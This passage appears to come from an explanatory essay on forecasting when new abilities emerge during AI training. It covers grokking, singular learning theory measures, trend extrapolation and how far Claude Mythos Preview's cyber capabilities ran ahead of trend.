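Howe also fixed a forecasting rule in advance and tested it on two new setups, where the predicted interval contained the actual time in 19 of 20 runs. The rule assumed a fixed number of steps between the signal and the ability, and it failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the size of the training steps more than doubled this lead. A proportional rule, which predicts that the ability will appear at about 1.19 times the step number of the signal, then worked in all five new runs. The loss curve gave only about 50 steps of warning.

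Howe's success resembles nuclear precursor analysis more than the lake experiments. The previous-token head is a precursor in the strict sense, because it is part of the mechanism that produces the ability. Howe also tried a statistical signal that required less knowledge of the mechanism. It first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before grokking, but it raised false alarms on new runs.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) links its results on grokking to critical slowing down. It predicts the time left until grokking from a measure of how spread out the network's internal activity or weights are, and reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps, roughly half the training run. But it counts the warning from the first step at which the prediction came within 20% of the true value, which can be identified only after the network has grokked.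 The measure explained only about half of the variation in the time left. It also tracks a gradual drift toward a threshold, which is different from the slower recovery after a disturbance that defines critical slowing down.

### Measures from singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that studies the shape of the loss around a solution. Its main measure, the local learning coefficient, indicates how flat the bottom of the valley is. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, ignoring a logarithmic factor,

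$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{k}$$

where $k$ is the coefficient. With a single weight $w$, a loss of $w^2$ gives $k = 1/2$, while $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom, gives $k = 1/4$.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked this coefficient in a language model with about 3 million parameters and in another model with about 50,000. Plateaus in the coefficient divided the language model's training into five stages. The model learned common word pairs first and longer phrases next, and then formed previous-token heads and induction heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that the researchers did not determine the main change in the fifth stage. A developer who saw such a signal during training would not know which ability to test for.

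Hoogland and colleagues identified the stages after training had finished. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can predict a transition in advance.

The theory also gives a reason to doubt that recovery must slow before a change. For $n$ training examples, it favors the solution with the lowest value of approximately

$$nL + k \ln n$$

where $L$ is the solution's average loss. Suppose a simple solution has $L = 0.11$ and $k = 10$, and a complex one has $L = 0.10$ and $k = 50$. The simple solution is better up to about 43,000 examples, and the complex one is better after that. The switch happens because the second valley has become preferable, and the first need not have flattened at all. Strictly speaking, the formula applies to an idealized form of learning, and its connection to ordinary training is still unclear.

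### Repeating and disturbing a training run

Optimists can point out that AI developers have far more control over the systems they study than climate scientists do. Developers can save a model at any step, start several copies from there, disturb some of them and time how long those take to recover. They can also train comparison models that cannot acquire the ability, to measure false alarms. Howe did 118 language-model runs on a single graphics card.

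Developers can also try to bring out an ability early. Charlie Snell and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear sooner. They could then use small models alone to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the hope that researchers will find levels of loss at which abilities such as strategic planning tend to appear, which would give developers time to prepare.

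These advantages mostly apply to small models. Howe points out that the largest models get only one training run each and that most worrying abilities have no known precursor. Disturbing the weights to look for slow recovery is also hard, because recovery slows only in the direction in which the valley is flattening, and a model with a trillion weights has a trillion directions to test.

Individual skills can also change abruptly while the loss curve stays smooth. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied public models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten copies of each size that differed only in their random starting point. Copies of the same size learned a simple repetition task at very different times, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. The overall loss gives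 little information about when a particular copy will acquire such a skill.

Baherwani and colleagues also took a model that had just learned a task and copied its attention patterns into the previous saved version, which recovered most of the skill. A model can therefore be close to gaining an ability that its test scores don't show.

Users can also add abilities after training, by giving a model software tools or training it further. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI hacking, argues that testing models without such additions understates the risk. Even a perfect signal from training would miss what the tools add, but tests of finished models can include the tools.

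### From one model to the next

Critical slowing down makes little sense for a series of models, because nothing pulls their scores back to an equilibrium. If a developer makes an unusually good model, the next one tends to build on it.

The standard procedure would also need far more data. A developer that released five major models a year would take ten years to fill a window of 50 measurements, and even monthly releases would take more than four years. Training methods and tests would change many times in that period. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute has built progressively harder tests since 2023 to keep up with the models, so a change in variance could easily come from the new tests.

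Developers and outside researchers therefore extrapolate trends by fitting a line to past scores and estimating when it will reach a worrying level. If the line rises by $b$ points a month and a new model scores $d$ points above it, the model is $d/b$ months ahead of trend. Extrapolation needs much less data than estimating variance, but it assumes progress will continue at its past pace.

In 2025, Jones and colleagues extrapolated from a small sample of queries to estimate the risk of rare harmful responses, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis, across up to 1,000 times as many queries. Their method predicts how an existing model will behave in heavy use, but not what the next model will be able to do.

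### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend

Extrapolating a trend can underestimate a new model's capabilities by months, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability led Anthropic to restrict its release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure the ability to exploit software flaws, into one index. Scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. The version of Mythos released to selected organizations in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

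Anyone who relied on the trend would have expected Mythos's level of skill around November 2026. A developer that planned to have its safeguards ready by then would have been seven months late.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend once its larger size is taken into account, because developers had regained the ability to build bigger models. If he is right, a trend line based on model size might have given Anthropic a more accurate forecast than one based on dates. But outsiders often don't know how large a model is until after its release, if ever.

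The size of the jump was also hard to see at first. Many of the tests first used to compare Mythos with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, meaning both models scored near the maximum. Some testers had also used an earlier version of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The gap became clear only after harder tests came out, and Epoch AI published its estimate two months after the April release. The seven-month figure therefore measures how surprising Mythos was in hindsight and provided no advance warning.

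The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because no unsaturated public test measured that skill. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's program for these organizations offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may have found more flaws simply because they searched harder. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked software library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Giving Mythos and an older model the same budget to search the same code would show how much of the increase came from the new model.
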